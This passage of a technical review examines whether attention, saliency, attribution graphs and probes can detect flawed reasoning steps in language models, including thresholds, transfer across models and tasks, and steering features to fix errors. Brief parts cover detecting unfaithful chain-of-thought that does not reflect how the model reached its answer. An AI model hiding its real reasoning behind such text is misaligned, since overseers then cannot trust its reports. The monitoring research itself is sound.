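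Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong. Because errors are rare, precision is low even on arithmetic, where the classifier performs much better. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, the classifier would catch 114 of 120 errors but also flag about 3,660 correct steps, for a precision of 3%.

Zhao and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all detection rates. Random guessing gets a score about equal to the share of steps that are wrong.

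| Set | Random guessing | Best baseline | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.38% | 0.97% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 5.59% | 28.92% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 10.80% | 14.3% |

The classifier could help pick out a short list of suspicious steps in arithmetic problems, but on GSM8K most of the steps on such a list would probably still be correct. It also needs training on the kind of problem it will check, since it does poorly on tasks it has not seen.

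### Which measurements predicted errors

To find out which measurements mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed one group at a time and retrained the arithmetic classifier.

| Measurements | AUROC | Correct steps flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 92.47% | 37.09% |
| Without overall statistics | 89.62% | 44.54% |
| Without node statistics | 88.31% | 49.07% |
| Without the shape of the graph | 90.89% | 39.19% |

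The node statistics mattered most and the shape of the graph least. This slightly weakens the claim that errors leave "structural fingerprints", because most of the signal remains without information about how the nodes connect. Shape may matter more for answers based on retrieved documents, where *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) finds deeper, more integrated graphs for correct answers than for unfaithful ones.

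For GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues show five measurements that differ between correct and wrong steps:

| Measurement | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Total active features | 0.855 |
| Features left after pruning | 0.719 |
| Average influence of a node | 0.662 |
| Graph density | 0.600 |
| Average link weight | 0.529 |

The first of these may mostly measure the length of the text. With 128 features per token in each of 32 layers, each token can add at most 4,096 active features. The plotted range of about 0.5 to 2 million therefore corresponds to roughly 120 to 490 tokens of question and reasoning. If the counts followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.855 would mean an AUROC of about 0.73, slightly higher than the full classifier's.

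Length could easily predict errors here, because longer problems tend to be harder and the researchers discard everything after the first error, so a wrong step is always the last one they keep. They report no baseline that uses only length or position. Subhnil and colleagues included one when they tried to locate the step that ruins a solution, and none of their individual hidden-state probes beat a rule that used only the length of the trace. The graph classifier still beat the baselines on arithmetic problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators, so problem size can't fully explain the result there.

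Another experiment also suggests that the GSM8K classifier detects risky situations rather than mistakes. Zhao and colleagues built the graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being classified. On arithmetic, the AUROC was 85.95% before the step and 92.47% after it, so the finished step added useful information. On GSM8K, it was 70.32% before and 70.17% after. The researchers describe a clear advantage for the later position on nearly all measures, but it performs better in only five of the nine comparisons.

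They also plotted all the measurements in two dimensions. Wrong steps formed a dense group within the wider spread of correct ones, and some regions contained only correct steps. The researchers interpret those regions as a "zone of computational integrity". But correct steps were at least 14 times as common as wrong ones, so they would probably spread over a wider area even if both groups had the same distribution.

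### Correcting a wrong step

A graph can also point to a feature that may have caused an error. Zhao and colleagues tried this on the expression (7 \* ((5 + 9) + 7)), which equals 147. The model's solution had three steps:

1. 5 + 9 = 14
2. 7 \* 14 = 98
3. 98 + 7 = 105

The second step is wrong because the model should have added 7 before multiplying. The classifier flagged this step, and its most important measurements pointed to an unusually high activation in a late layer. In the graph, the researchers found one very active last-layer feature, number 91814, which they associated with multiplication.

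They reran the model up to the error and set this feature's activation to zero. The model now wrote 14 + 7 = 21 as its second step, then 7 \* 21 = 147.

In a second case, they instead strengthened a feature associated with multiplication. The model had correctly worked out that the expression after the minus sign in (−(5 + (4 \* 9))) equals 41, but then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. With the feature strengthened, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41. He and colleagues similarly corrected a line in a binary search program by switching off one feature.

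These cases show that single features can change what the model does next. They are weaker evidence that the classifier's measurements reflect the causes of errors, because anyone who saw that the model had multiplied too early might have tried suppressing a multiplication feature without a classifier. Zhao and colleagues report no success rate over many errors and no comparison with switching off other active features. They call the first case a proof of concept, not a general solution, but they also conclude that the error signatures play a causal role.

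### Computational cost

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as "too computationally intensive to be intended as a practical, drop-in verifier" and present it as a scientific tool for studying how reasoning fails. It requires a transcoder for every layer, which they trained on 32 H200 GPUs, and a new graph for every step. They estimate that it needs orders of magnitude more computation than methods based on outputs or hidden states.

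Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduce the amount of computation by tracing only a few informative tokens in each sentence. They use the graphs for a different purpose, to detect reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

Subhnil and colleagues skip the graphs and train a classifier directly on transcoder activations. Given a failed solution, it predicts whether the problem was beyond the model's ability or whether a single step ruined an attempt that could have succeeded. Its AUROC exceeded that of the best baseline without hidden states by 0.055 for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 0.049 for one with 4 billion. The same classifier did worse on ordinary hidden states, so transcoder features may be useful even without the graphs, which take a lot of compute.

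## Whether a cut-off carries over to another model or task

A cut-off saves work only if it also holds for unlabelled traces, which may come from another model or concern another subject. Three things could carry over separately: the direction of the effect (for example, that good reasoning scores higher than bad), the layer or metric that best separates the groups, and the numerical threshold. If the scores shift to a different scale, for instance, good reasoning could still score higher than bad, but the old threshold would no longer separate them correctly.

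| Study | Direction | Layer or metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Similar in other models on most datasets, judging by plots | Early peak shown in two models | Set for each model and dataset |
| Yan and colleagues | Errors inspected in one model | Same measure in each layer | Same formula everywhere, but it flags tokens, not traces |
| Xu and colleagues | Same in three models | First and last quarters of the layers | None |
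| Chen and colleagues | Pattern in correct traces of three models, compared with wrong ones by annotators in one | Middle to late layers | None for whole traces |
| Noël | Consistent for HFER, not for all metrics | Varies by model | Fails without recalibration |
| Zhao and colleagues | One model, worse than chance in two of six task transfers | One model | Not tested separately |

The direction has the most support, but much of it comes from plots of selected or averaged traces.

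### Moving a threshold between models

In the only direct test, Noël took a threshold that classified 94.1% of proofs correctly for Llama-3.1-8B and applied it unchanged to three other models. The last column gives the accuracy of calling every proof invalid, calculated from the published label counts.

| New model | Accuracy with the old threshold | Accuracy of always answering "invalid" |
|---|---|---|
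| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.9% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 58.8% |

Noël attributes the failure to differences in scale. In layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, the high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) averages 0.051 for valid proofs and 0.107 for invalid ones. In layer 26 of Phi-3.5-mini, the averages are 0.312 and 0.560. Any threshold between the two Llama averages would reject nearly every valid proof if applied to Phi-3.5-mini.

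Some of the failure may come from mismatched layers. The best layer in Llama-3.1-8B is number 30, but Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. Noël doesn't say which layer replaced it in those models, and the choice affects how well a threshold carries over. The midpoint between the two group averages in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B is about 0.25. In layer 26 of Qwen2.5-7B, the averages are 0.236 and 0.405, so a threshold of 0.25 would still classify about 82% of proofs correctly if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. In layer 12, where the averages are 0.073 and 0.105, the same threshold would accept almost every proof.

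Noël concludes that about 50 labelled examples are enough to calibrate a new model, which is plausible because a tuned threshold worked well for each model under the corrected labels. But the supporting figure, 91.8% accuracy after calibration on 50 examples, comes from Llama-3.1-8B itself. The transfer test doesn't include the other three models' accuracy after recalibration.

HFER's AUROC was 0.923 without labels and 0.962 with 50 labels. Moving a threshold can't change an AUROC, so the labels also seem to have been used for something besides setting the threshold, presumably to choose the layer.

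Noël says the effects have the same direction in all architectures. The detailed results support this for HFER, which is lower for valid proofs wherever it appears among a model's ten best measurements, but contradict it for spectral entropy and smoothness. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs have lower spectral entropy than invalid ones in layer 25 (1.82 versus 2.45) but higher entropy in layer 27 (3.03 versus 2.44). Smoothness is higher for valid proofs in the late layers of Phi-3.5-mini and lower in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Someone who carried over the metric but picked the wrong layer could end up with a classifier that tends to label valid proofs invalid and invalid ones valid.

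Evidence from hidden states also suggests that models share only a weak signal of correctness. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested whether information about correctness in one model's hidden states helps predict correctness in another. These predictions beat always guessing the more common class for 78 of 91 pairs of models, but the gain was only 3.2 percentage points. The study also found that attention was more diffuse on harder problems in all six models it examined, with moderate correlations (0.41 to 0.48). If saliency scores differ in the same direction between sound and flawed reasoning across models, the difference may therefore reflect problem difficulty more than the quality of the reasoning.

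### Sliding windows and mixtures of experts

Noël also argues that a model's architecture determines which metric works. Mistral-7B uses sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The best metric for Mistral-7B was smoothness in layer 26 (d = 2.09), while HFER reached 1.87 in its best listed layer. Noël suggests that the window moves the signal from global patterns to local ones.

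Mistral-7B's sliding window is unlikely to be the reason it did best with smoothness. The window has no direct effect on texts shorter than 4,096 tokens, and Noël gives typical proof lengths of under 1,000, so every token can attend to all earlier ones, as in the other models. Phi-3.5-mini, which Noël lists as having ordinary attention, also did best with smoothness. And under nested cross-validation, HFER was chosen for Mistral-7B more often than smoothness or any other metric. The best metric changes between models, but a single model with a sliding window can't show that the window is responsible.

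The other unusual architecture is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks. In Qwen-MoE, spectral entropy gave the largest effect on a balanced set of 100 proofs (d = 1.67), compared with about 3.0 for the best ordinary models. Noël calls this smaller effect a "sparsity penalty".

On the full set of 454 proofs, however, the same model reached a Cohen's d of 2.73, within the range of the ordinary models (2.09 to 3.30). This comparison is fairer because those models were also measured on the full set. The effect for HFER in layer 22 fell from 2.54 on the full set to 1.65 on the balanced set of 100 proofs. Changing the ratio of valid to invalid proofs should not by itself shrink Cohen's d that much, so the 100 proofs probably differed in some other way, such as difficulty.

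### Moving a classifier between tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained their graph classifier on one kind of problem and tested it on the others, always with Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives an AUROC.

| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87% | 61.58% | 45.77% | 65.18% | 58.81% |
| Arithmetic | 69.59% | 92.47% | 55.11% | 90.51% | 76.45% |
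| GSM8K | 44.37% | 57.04% | 70.17% | 70.62% | 62.55% |

In the six cases where the training and test tasks differ, the classifier beat the best baseline only once, when it was trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean problems. Transfer between Boolean problems and GSM8K was worse than chance in both directions, so some measurements that indicate errors in one task may indicate correct steps in the other. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of the wrong GSM8K steps, the classifier trained on arithmetic also flagged 94.37% of the correct ones, which is about the same as flagging 95% of all steps at random.

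The arithmetic result is the most surprising, because GSM8K problems also consist mostly of arithmetic. But GSM8K problems are written in ordinary language, so a model can calculate correctly and still go wrong by misreading the question.

Training on all three tasks together worked much better. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a single classifier can learn several kinds of error. On arithmetic, the combined classifier nearly matched the one trained on arithmetic alone. On GSM8K it was 0.45 points better, which is too little to mean much, especially as its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 14.3% to 12.66%. On Boolean problems it lost more than 10 points, probably because errors from the other tasks dominated the training. The Boolean set contributes only about 250 of the roughly 2,700 wrong steps in the three sets. The combined classifier was trained on labelled examples of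 every task on which it was tested, so its results don't show that it would work on a fourth task.

Transfer between more similar tasks can succeed. *From Table to Cell* (2026) trains a verifier for questions about tables, using 1,600 examples labelled by whether the final answer was right. Its only signal is how well the model's attention matches the table cells that another model has marked as relevant. After training on one dataset, the verifier worked on seven others without retuning or loss of performance. All eight datasets involve tables, and the marked cells provide a reference for where attention should go in each new question. A score based only on the strength or spread of attention has no such reference.

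### Why raw scores shift

A cut-off can fail to carry over partly because a token's attention weights add up to 1, so an average over token pairs shrinks as the text grows. Suppose a reasoning token gives 0.4 of its attention to the question. The average per pair is 0.4 / 50 = 0.008 if the question has 50 tokens, but 0.002 if it has 200. A cut-off of 0.005 would pass the first trace and reject the second, although both give the question the same share of attention.

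Saliency scores also shrink when the model is confident. Xu and colleagues use row normalisation to turn each token's scores into shares, which removes this difference. In each of the invented cases below, 40% of a reasoning token's saliency is on the question.

| Case | Question tokens | Total saliency of the token | Raw average per pair | Average after row normalisation | Summed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
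| Short question | 50 | 0.20 | 0.0016 | 0.008 | 40% |
| Short question, confident model | 50 | 0.02 | 0.00016 | 0.008 | 40% |
| Long question | 200 | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 40% |

Row normalisation makes the first two cases equal but leaves the effect of length, which could be removed by adding up the shares instead of averaging them. Yuan and colleagues do neither, so their threshold of 5.5 millionths for one model on GSM8K depends on both confidence and length. If a question became twice as long while its total saliency stayed the same, a flow of 8 millionths would fall to 4, below the threshold.

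Even a summed share is not fully comparable across models or tasks. In a longer trace, attention is spread over more text, so the question's share may fall even if the reasoning is no worse. Models also differ in how much attention they give to the first token of the prompt. If one model gives it 30% and another 70%, and both give the question 40% of what is left, the question's shares are 28% and 12%.

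Chen and colleagues' centroid avoids some of these problems because they rescale attention within the reasoning and express positions as fractions of the trace. Evenly spread attention gives a centroid of about 0.5 whether the trace has 500 tokens or 5,000. But their score needs an answer long enough for the centroid to move, so a threshold set on written-out solutions may not suit tasks with single-letter answers.

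Ranking several attempts at the same problem, as in Yuan and colleagues' vote and Noël's selection among 16 proofs, requires no fixed threshold. But some attempt always ranks first, even if all of them are wrong.

### When errors are rarer

A detector can keep the same error rates on a new task and still become much less useful if wrong steps are rarer there. Suppose it flags 85% of wrong steps (its sensitivity) and passes 85% of correct ones (its specificity). Among 10,000 steps of which 5% are wrong, it flags 425 of the 500 wrong steps and 1,425 of the 9,500 correct ones, so only 23% of the 1,850 flagged steps are wrong.

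The next table repeats this calculation for other error rates, including those in the three datasets of Zhao and colleagues.

| Steps that are wrong | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 6.6% (GSM8K) | 29% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 1.2% (arithmetic) | 6% |
| 0.2% (Boolean) | 1% |

The best threshold also depends on how common errors are. If 5% of steps are wrong, the detector above classifies about 85% of steps correctly, while accepting every step would be correct about 95% of the time. If the scores of sound and wrong steps follow bell curves of equal width, the most accurate threshold would be much stricter. About 72% of the steps it flagged would be wrong, but it would catch only 35% of the wrong steps. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a missed error does.

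Rare errors also make recalibration harder. In Noël's corrected data, 40% to 45% of the proofs are valid, so a sample of fifty labelled proofs contains plenty of valid and invalid ones. If only 5% of reasoning steps are wrong, a sample of fifty steps contains two or three wrong ones on average, and about one sample in 13 contains none. Collecting 25 wrong steps would take about 500 labels at that rate, and about 2,100 at the error rate in the arithmetic set.

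### Access and larger models

All these methods need a model's weights, and saliency scores and attribution graphs also need gradients. Developers of the strongest current systems don't release the weights, so outsiders can't compute the scores for those systems. A user could run a closed model's reasoning through an open one, much as Noël runs finished proofs through models that didn't write them. But the score would then describe how the open model processes the text, and a small model may process a sound argument badly if it is too hard for that model.

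Long traces are an obstacle even with full access. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the longest that Xu and colleagues let a model generate, one head's attention matrix takes about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Storing all the matrices for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would take about 2 terabytes, so a program has to process them in parts. Noël's full graph calculation took 47 seconds for 10,000 tokens, while a method that computes only some of the patterns took 0.8 seconds.

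The models are also small by current standards. Those tested by Chen and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Noël had at most 8 billion parameters, except for Noël's Qwen-MoE, which has about 14 billion but uses only 2.7 billion for each token. The largest model Xu and colleagues tested had 32 billion. Yuan and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter model, but only with the vote, which has no cut-off.

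The closest test on much larger reasoning models uses their hidden states instead of attention-based saliency scores. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B to predict the final answer from part of the reasoning. These are called attention probes because they learn their own weights for combining tokens, but they don't measure the model's attention. Probes trained on MMLU exam questions also worked on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and further training on 20 of those questions barely helped.

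This is encouraging for transfer between tasks, although both sets use four-option multiple-choice questions. The useful layers still differed between the models. They were the second half in DeepSeek-R1 and the last three quarters in GPT-OSS-120B. The probes also predict which answer the model will give, whether or not it is right, so they don't test whether reasoning is sound.

On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues' probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer with high accuracy near the start of its reasoning. For smaller models trained to imitate it, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose only late in the trace. If a large model often settles on the answer to an easy question before writing most of its reasoning, the answer may depend less on that text. A weak flow from reasoning to answer would then be normal for easy questions, and a threshold set on a small model could wrongly flag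 the reasoning as flawed.

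## Why the scores can mislead

Even a threshold that suits the model and the task can mislead, because attention weights and saliency scores only roughly measure which words a model used. A model can also draw heavily on earlier words and still reason badly.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving attention to other words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace mainly tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with one attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews and recognising diabetes in hospital records.

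The attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words before the attention layer, it was about 0.65 on both. Transformers mix information between words in every layer, so a token in a late layer may receive attention because of information its vector has picked up from other words.

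Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. One review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The network attended strongly to "waste" and gave the review a 1% probability of being positive. The probability was still 1% with other weights that focused on "was". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. Positive diabetes cases were an exception, since a few words in the record decided the outcome and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

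In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but disputed the second experiment. A network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, so it might never produce the weights that someone else picks for a single review. A film review also has 179 tokens on average, while the prediction is a single number, so many different sets of weights can lead to the same result, and finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

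They made the test harder by training complete networks to copy the original predictions while attending as differently as possible, and this still worked. On film reviews, one such network had an F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. But the altered weights were much less useful in a different model. A simple classifier that sees each word in isolation scored 0.905 when it weighted the words by the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an altered network. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

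Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation must be the prediction's true cause or only a plausible account of it. A classifier of reasoning traces needs neither, because its scores can be useful if they merely correlate with reasoning quality. But claims about why reasoning failed, such as that the model lost track of the question, require attention to show what information the model used.

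### What the gradient repairs

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether gradients identify important inputs better than attention does. They set attention weights to zero one at a time from the highest-ranked down, rescaling the rest each time, until the network's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention did poorly. In one type of network, removing the item with the most attention changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of cases.

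Ranking by gradient worked better than ranking by attention. In 10 of the 16 networks that mixed information between words, it needed fewer removals in more than half of the test cases. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often reduced the number slightly further. These results support using saliency instead of raw attention, although most of the improvement came from the gradient alone.

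The gradient doesn't undo the mixing of information between tokens. Many decisions changed only after the researchers had removed a large share of the items, whichever ranking they used. Their rankings also kept the sign of the gradient, so the items that most supported the decision came first, whereas the saliency scores in studies of reasoning discard the sign.

### The lost sign

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the largest score for each prediction and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction that the score's sign implied. The table shows how often it moved in the opposite direction.

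| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × absolute value of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

Attention weights are never negative, so the last row uses the same product as the saliency score. In 7% to 25% of cases, the input with the highest score had lowered the model's confidence in its prediction. Liu and colleagues tested older text and image classifiers, but the scores got the direction of an input's effect wrong more often when the models had more layers, so the problem may be worse in large language models.

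Saliency scores make it hard to tell whether a model relied on a mistake in its reasoning trace or overcame it. Suppose a model first calculates 35, then corrects it to 22. If its attention to "35" made "22" less likely, that connection gets a high saliency score, just as it would if the model had relied on the earlier number.

### Attention sinks

Multiplying by the gradient also helps with attention sinks, such as the first token of a prompt. The gradient for an attention weight is the dot product of the token's value vector and the gradient for the head's output. If the value vector is close to zero, the saliency is too, even if the weight is large. Scores that use only attention weights lack this correction. In Noël's attention graph, for example, a sink has strong links to many other tokens and can affect the shape of the whole graph.

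But saliency can understate a sink's influence, because attention that goes to the sink is not available to other tokens. One can include this effect by taking the gradient with respect to the similarity z(j), before softmax turns the similarities into weights:

∂L/∂z(j) = a(j) · (g(j) − Σ a(k) · g(k)), with the sum over all tokens k

Here a(j) is the attention weight on token j and g(j) is the gradient for that weight. In the earlier example, the first token had a weight of 0.70 and a gradient of 0.05, so its saliency was 0.035, the lowest of the three tokens. The sum in the formula is −0.105, so the new value is 0.70 × (0.05 + 0.105) = 0.109. This is about three times the saliency and moves the first token from third place to second. Most of the increase comes from the attention it takes away from "12", the number the model needed.

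### How confidence changes the score

Saliency also depends on how sure the model is of its next token. The model gives every possible next token k a raw score z(k), called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities p(k). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is

∂L/∂z(k) = p(k) − y(k)

where the target y(k) is 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 for all others. Let s(k) be the rate at which logit k changes with an attention weight a. By the chain rule,

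∂L/∂a = Σ (p(k) − y(k)) · s(k), summed over all possible tokens

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the model writes the first with probability p. The sum is then (p − 1) · s(1) + (1 − p) · s(2), so the saliency score is

|a · ∂L/∂a| = a · (1 − p) · |s(1) − s(2)|

If p rises from 60% to 99% while the attention weight and the sensitivities stay the same, the factor 1 − p falls from 0.40 to 0.01, and the score becomes 40 times smaller. The formula is the same for a full vocabulary, except that s(2) becomes the average sensitivity of all the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

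Some of this drop reflects a real difference, because a very confident model can lose one source of support and still put a high probability on the same token. But the score exaggerates the effect. In the table, an invented connection adds 4 to the difference between the two logits.

| Probability of the written token | Saliency | True rise in loss without the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.60 | 3.11 |
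| 99% | 0.04 | 0.43 |

The true effect becomes about 7 times smaller, while the saliency becomes 40 times smaller.

Raw thresholds have a serious flaw, because they can reject a trace when the model becomes more confident. Yuan and colleagues compute the loss at a single point, so their whole score is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence. Suppose a trace scores 8 millionths when the model is 99% sure. If the model is 99.9% sure instead and nothing else changes, the score falls to 0.8 millionths. That is far below their threshold of 5.5 millionths, so the program would reject the trace.

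Confidence probably doesn't explain why the good cases had higher average saliency. If models are usually more confident when they are right, confidence should have lowered the saliency of those cases. But it may help explain why the lowest threshold replaced so many right answers, since the traces with the lowest scores may include those with the most confident answers.

The row normalisation of Xu and colleagues removes the factor 1 − p, because it is the same for every score of a given output token. Another option is to use the logits instead of the loss, but this can make the scores depend on confidence in a different way. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which applies saliency to models that reason about images, builds its maps from contributions to the logits. Answer tokens with low confidence and small logits therefore count for less in its maps, whereas with cross-entropy they count for more.

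The most direct check would be to compute saliency and plain confidence on the same traces and test whether saliency still predicts errors after controlling for confidence. This is especially important for a raw saliency score, which contains the model's confidence by construction. Noël made a similar comparison in a proof-selection test, but for the attention graph, which uses no gradients.

### A stress test with a known answer

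Researchers can rarely tell which words a model used. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues created a case where this is fairly clear by hiding a sentence such as 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long, unrelated text and asking the model for the password. When the model answers correctly, a good method should assign its scores to the hidden sentence, the question and the general instructions.

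The table shows the share of the total score that fell on these relevant parts for Mistral-7B. AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time and records the effect, while AT2 is a learned linear model.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Input × gradient | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% |
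| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3% | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues tested six earlier methods on inputs of 10,000 tokens, and all six put more than 94% of their scores on irrelevant text. Attention Bias Optimization, the researchers' own method, still put about 85% there. It adds an adjustable number to each input token's similarity before softmax and searches for small adjustments that make the model's answer more likely. Each token's score is the size of its adjustment.

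These figures make the methods look worse at finding the relevant text than they are. The relevant parts made up 0.7% of the longer prompt but received 5.6% of AT2's total score, so a relevant token scored about eight times as high as an irrelevant one on average. Most of the total went to irrelevant text because there was so much of it.

A second experiment confirms that the rankings can be useful. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and had Qwen3-14B answer questions about what was left. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was 79.6% with ranking by gradient size and 45.5% with the baseline that scores all tokens equally. With 5% left, accuracy was 10.1% with gradient size, 36.2% with AT2 and 51.2% with the new method.

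For long reasoning traces, adding up the saliency scores avoids the length dependence of averages, but it also adds up the small scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens.

The stress test is limited evidence about saliency scores for reasoning, because its main comparison doesn't include attention multiplied by its gradient and finding a password requires no reasoning. The unrelated text may also affect the calculation in ways that have nothing to do with its meaning. In one example, AT2 gave substantial scores to punctuation and common words such as "the". Zhang and colleagues count all of these scores as mistakes, but some of the tokens might serve as attention sinks, in which case removing them could change the output.

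Zhang and colleagues also used attention to correct reasoning. In one problem, 20% of the 20 students in a dance class take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. A model overlooked the word "remaining" and answered that 55% take hip-hop. When the researchers increased attention to that word, the model gave the right answer, 60%. The same approach corrected 45 of 50 GSM8K problems that the model had misread. This is good evidence that attention to the question can affect the reasoning. But the researchers chose the problems and the overlooked words by hand, and a score has to find errors in new traces without that help.

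### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared attention with a more direct measure of influence. They studied 20 reasoning traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one right and one wrong for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they had the model finish the trace 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. A sentence counts as important if the answers change when the model replaces it with one that has a different meaning.

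In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It initially multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which wrongly counts the leading zero. In sentence 13, it switched to converting the number to decimal first, which led to the right answer, 19. Accuracy under resampling rose sharply at that sentence.

The researchers compared resampling with two measures based on attention. The first uses "receiver heads", which concentrate attention on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have more influence on later sentences, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22. The second measure blocks all attention to a sentence and records how much the model's predictions for later sentences change. Its correlation with resampling was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

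Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. Resampling includes indirect effects, for example, while blocking attention is meant to isolate direct ones. Still, a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. The attention measures can also mislead because a sentence's position affects how much attention it receives, and because blocking attention creates conditions the model wasn't trained on.

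Which sentences count as important also depends on how importance is measured. When the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, calculations changed the answer most. With resampling, sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more, because once the model has a plan, it often arrives at the same calculation. Receiver heads also gave little attention to calculations. A calculation error can therefore lead to a wrong answer without standing out in the attention pattern.

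### Rewarding a model for using its reasoning

Another way to measure what an answer needs is to hide the reasoning and see how much of it the model must get back. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) does this with a learned mask. It first reduces attention to every token of the reasoning, then adjusts the mask over 200 steps to make the answer likely again, without changing the model. The answer seems to need the tokens that regain attention.

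Like Attention Bias Optimization, the mask acts before softmax, so the attention weights still add up to 1. Masking also tests the tokens' combined effect, whereas a saliency score estimates the effect of each connection separately.

The researchers turn the mask into a reward and train Llama-3.2-3B to produce both right answers and reasoning that affects those answers. As printed, their formula gives a token the value 1 if it stays suppressed and 0 if it regains full attention, so the average would be highest for reasoning that the answer doesn't need. The text describes the opposite, so the formula probably contains an error.

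The reward shortened the reasoning on GSM8K by 44%, from 187 to 104 tokens, compared with training on right answers alone. The share of numbers rose from 11.4% to 16.8%. The share of problems with at least one right answer in four attempts barely changed, from 90.0% to 89.6%, although this measure can hide a drop in the accuracy of single attempts. A control that rewarded short reasoning would have shown how much of the change depends on the mask.

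Höth and colleagues point out that reasoning can influence an answer without accurately reflecting how the model reached it. They plan to test that separately. They also worry that the reward may discourage phrases such as "Wait, let me rethink", which can help a model correct itself. The answer may also depend on a wrong step as much as on a right one. If a model miscalculates and then uses the result, the mask has to restore attention to the mistake to recover the answer.

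### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Models can also reach the right answer without relying on the faulty reasoning they wrote. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) checked 50 reasoning-answer pairs that Llama-3.1-8B produced for each of six datasets. Two of these, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, consist of logic puzzles in which the model draws conclusions from a list of facts and rules.

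| Dataset | Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | Flawed reasoning, right answer | Share of right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 6 | 17 | 39% |
| ProofWriter | 29 | 7 | 33% |
| AQuA | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| GSM8K | 8 | 1 | 2% |

The other two datasets, which test common sense, had one such case between them. A score that detected every wrong answer would catch only 6 of the 23 flawed traces on ProntoQA, but 8 of 9 on GSM8K. Labelling reasoning by its answer therefore works much better for some tasks than for others.

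Lucky guesses explain part of the difference. ProntoQA asks whether a statement is true or false, so guessing would give about 11 or 12 right answers in 23 flawed traces. The model got 17, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. A lucky guess is much less likely on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number.

Li and colleagues found that the model could also take information directly from the question. In one puzzle, the written reasoning left out the fact that Gary is quiet and the rule that round, quiet things are not blue, but the model still answered correctly. They used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over 20 steps, to rank the statements in the question by their influence on the answer. When flawed reasoning led to a right answer, the statements missing from the reasoning ranked near the top more often than in a random ranking or in the average case. The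 reasoning also had less influence on the answer than it did when both the reasoning and the answer were correct.

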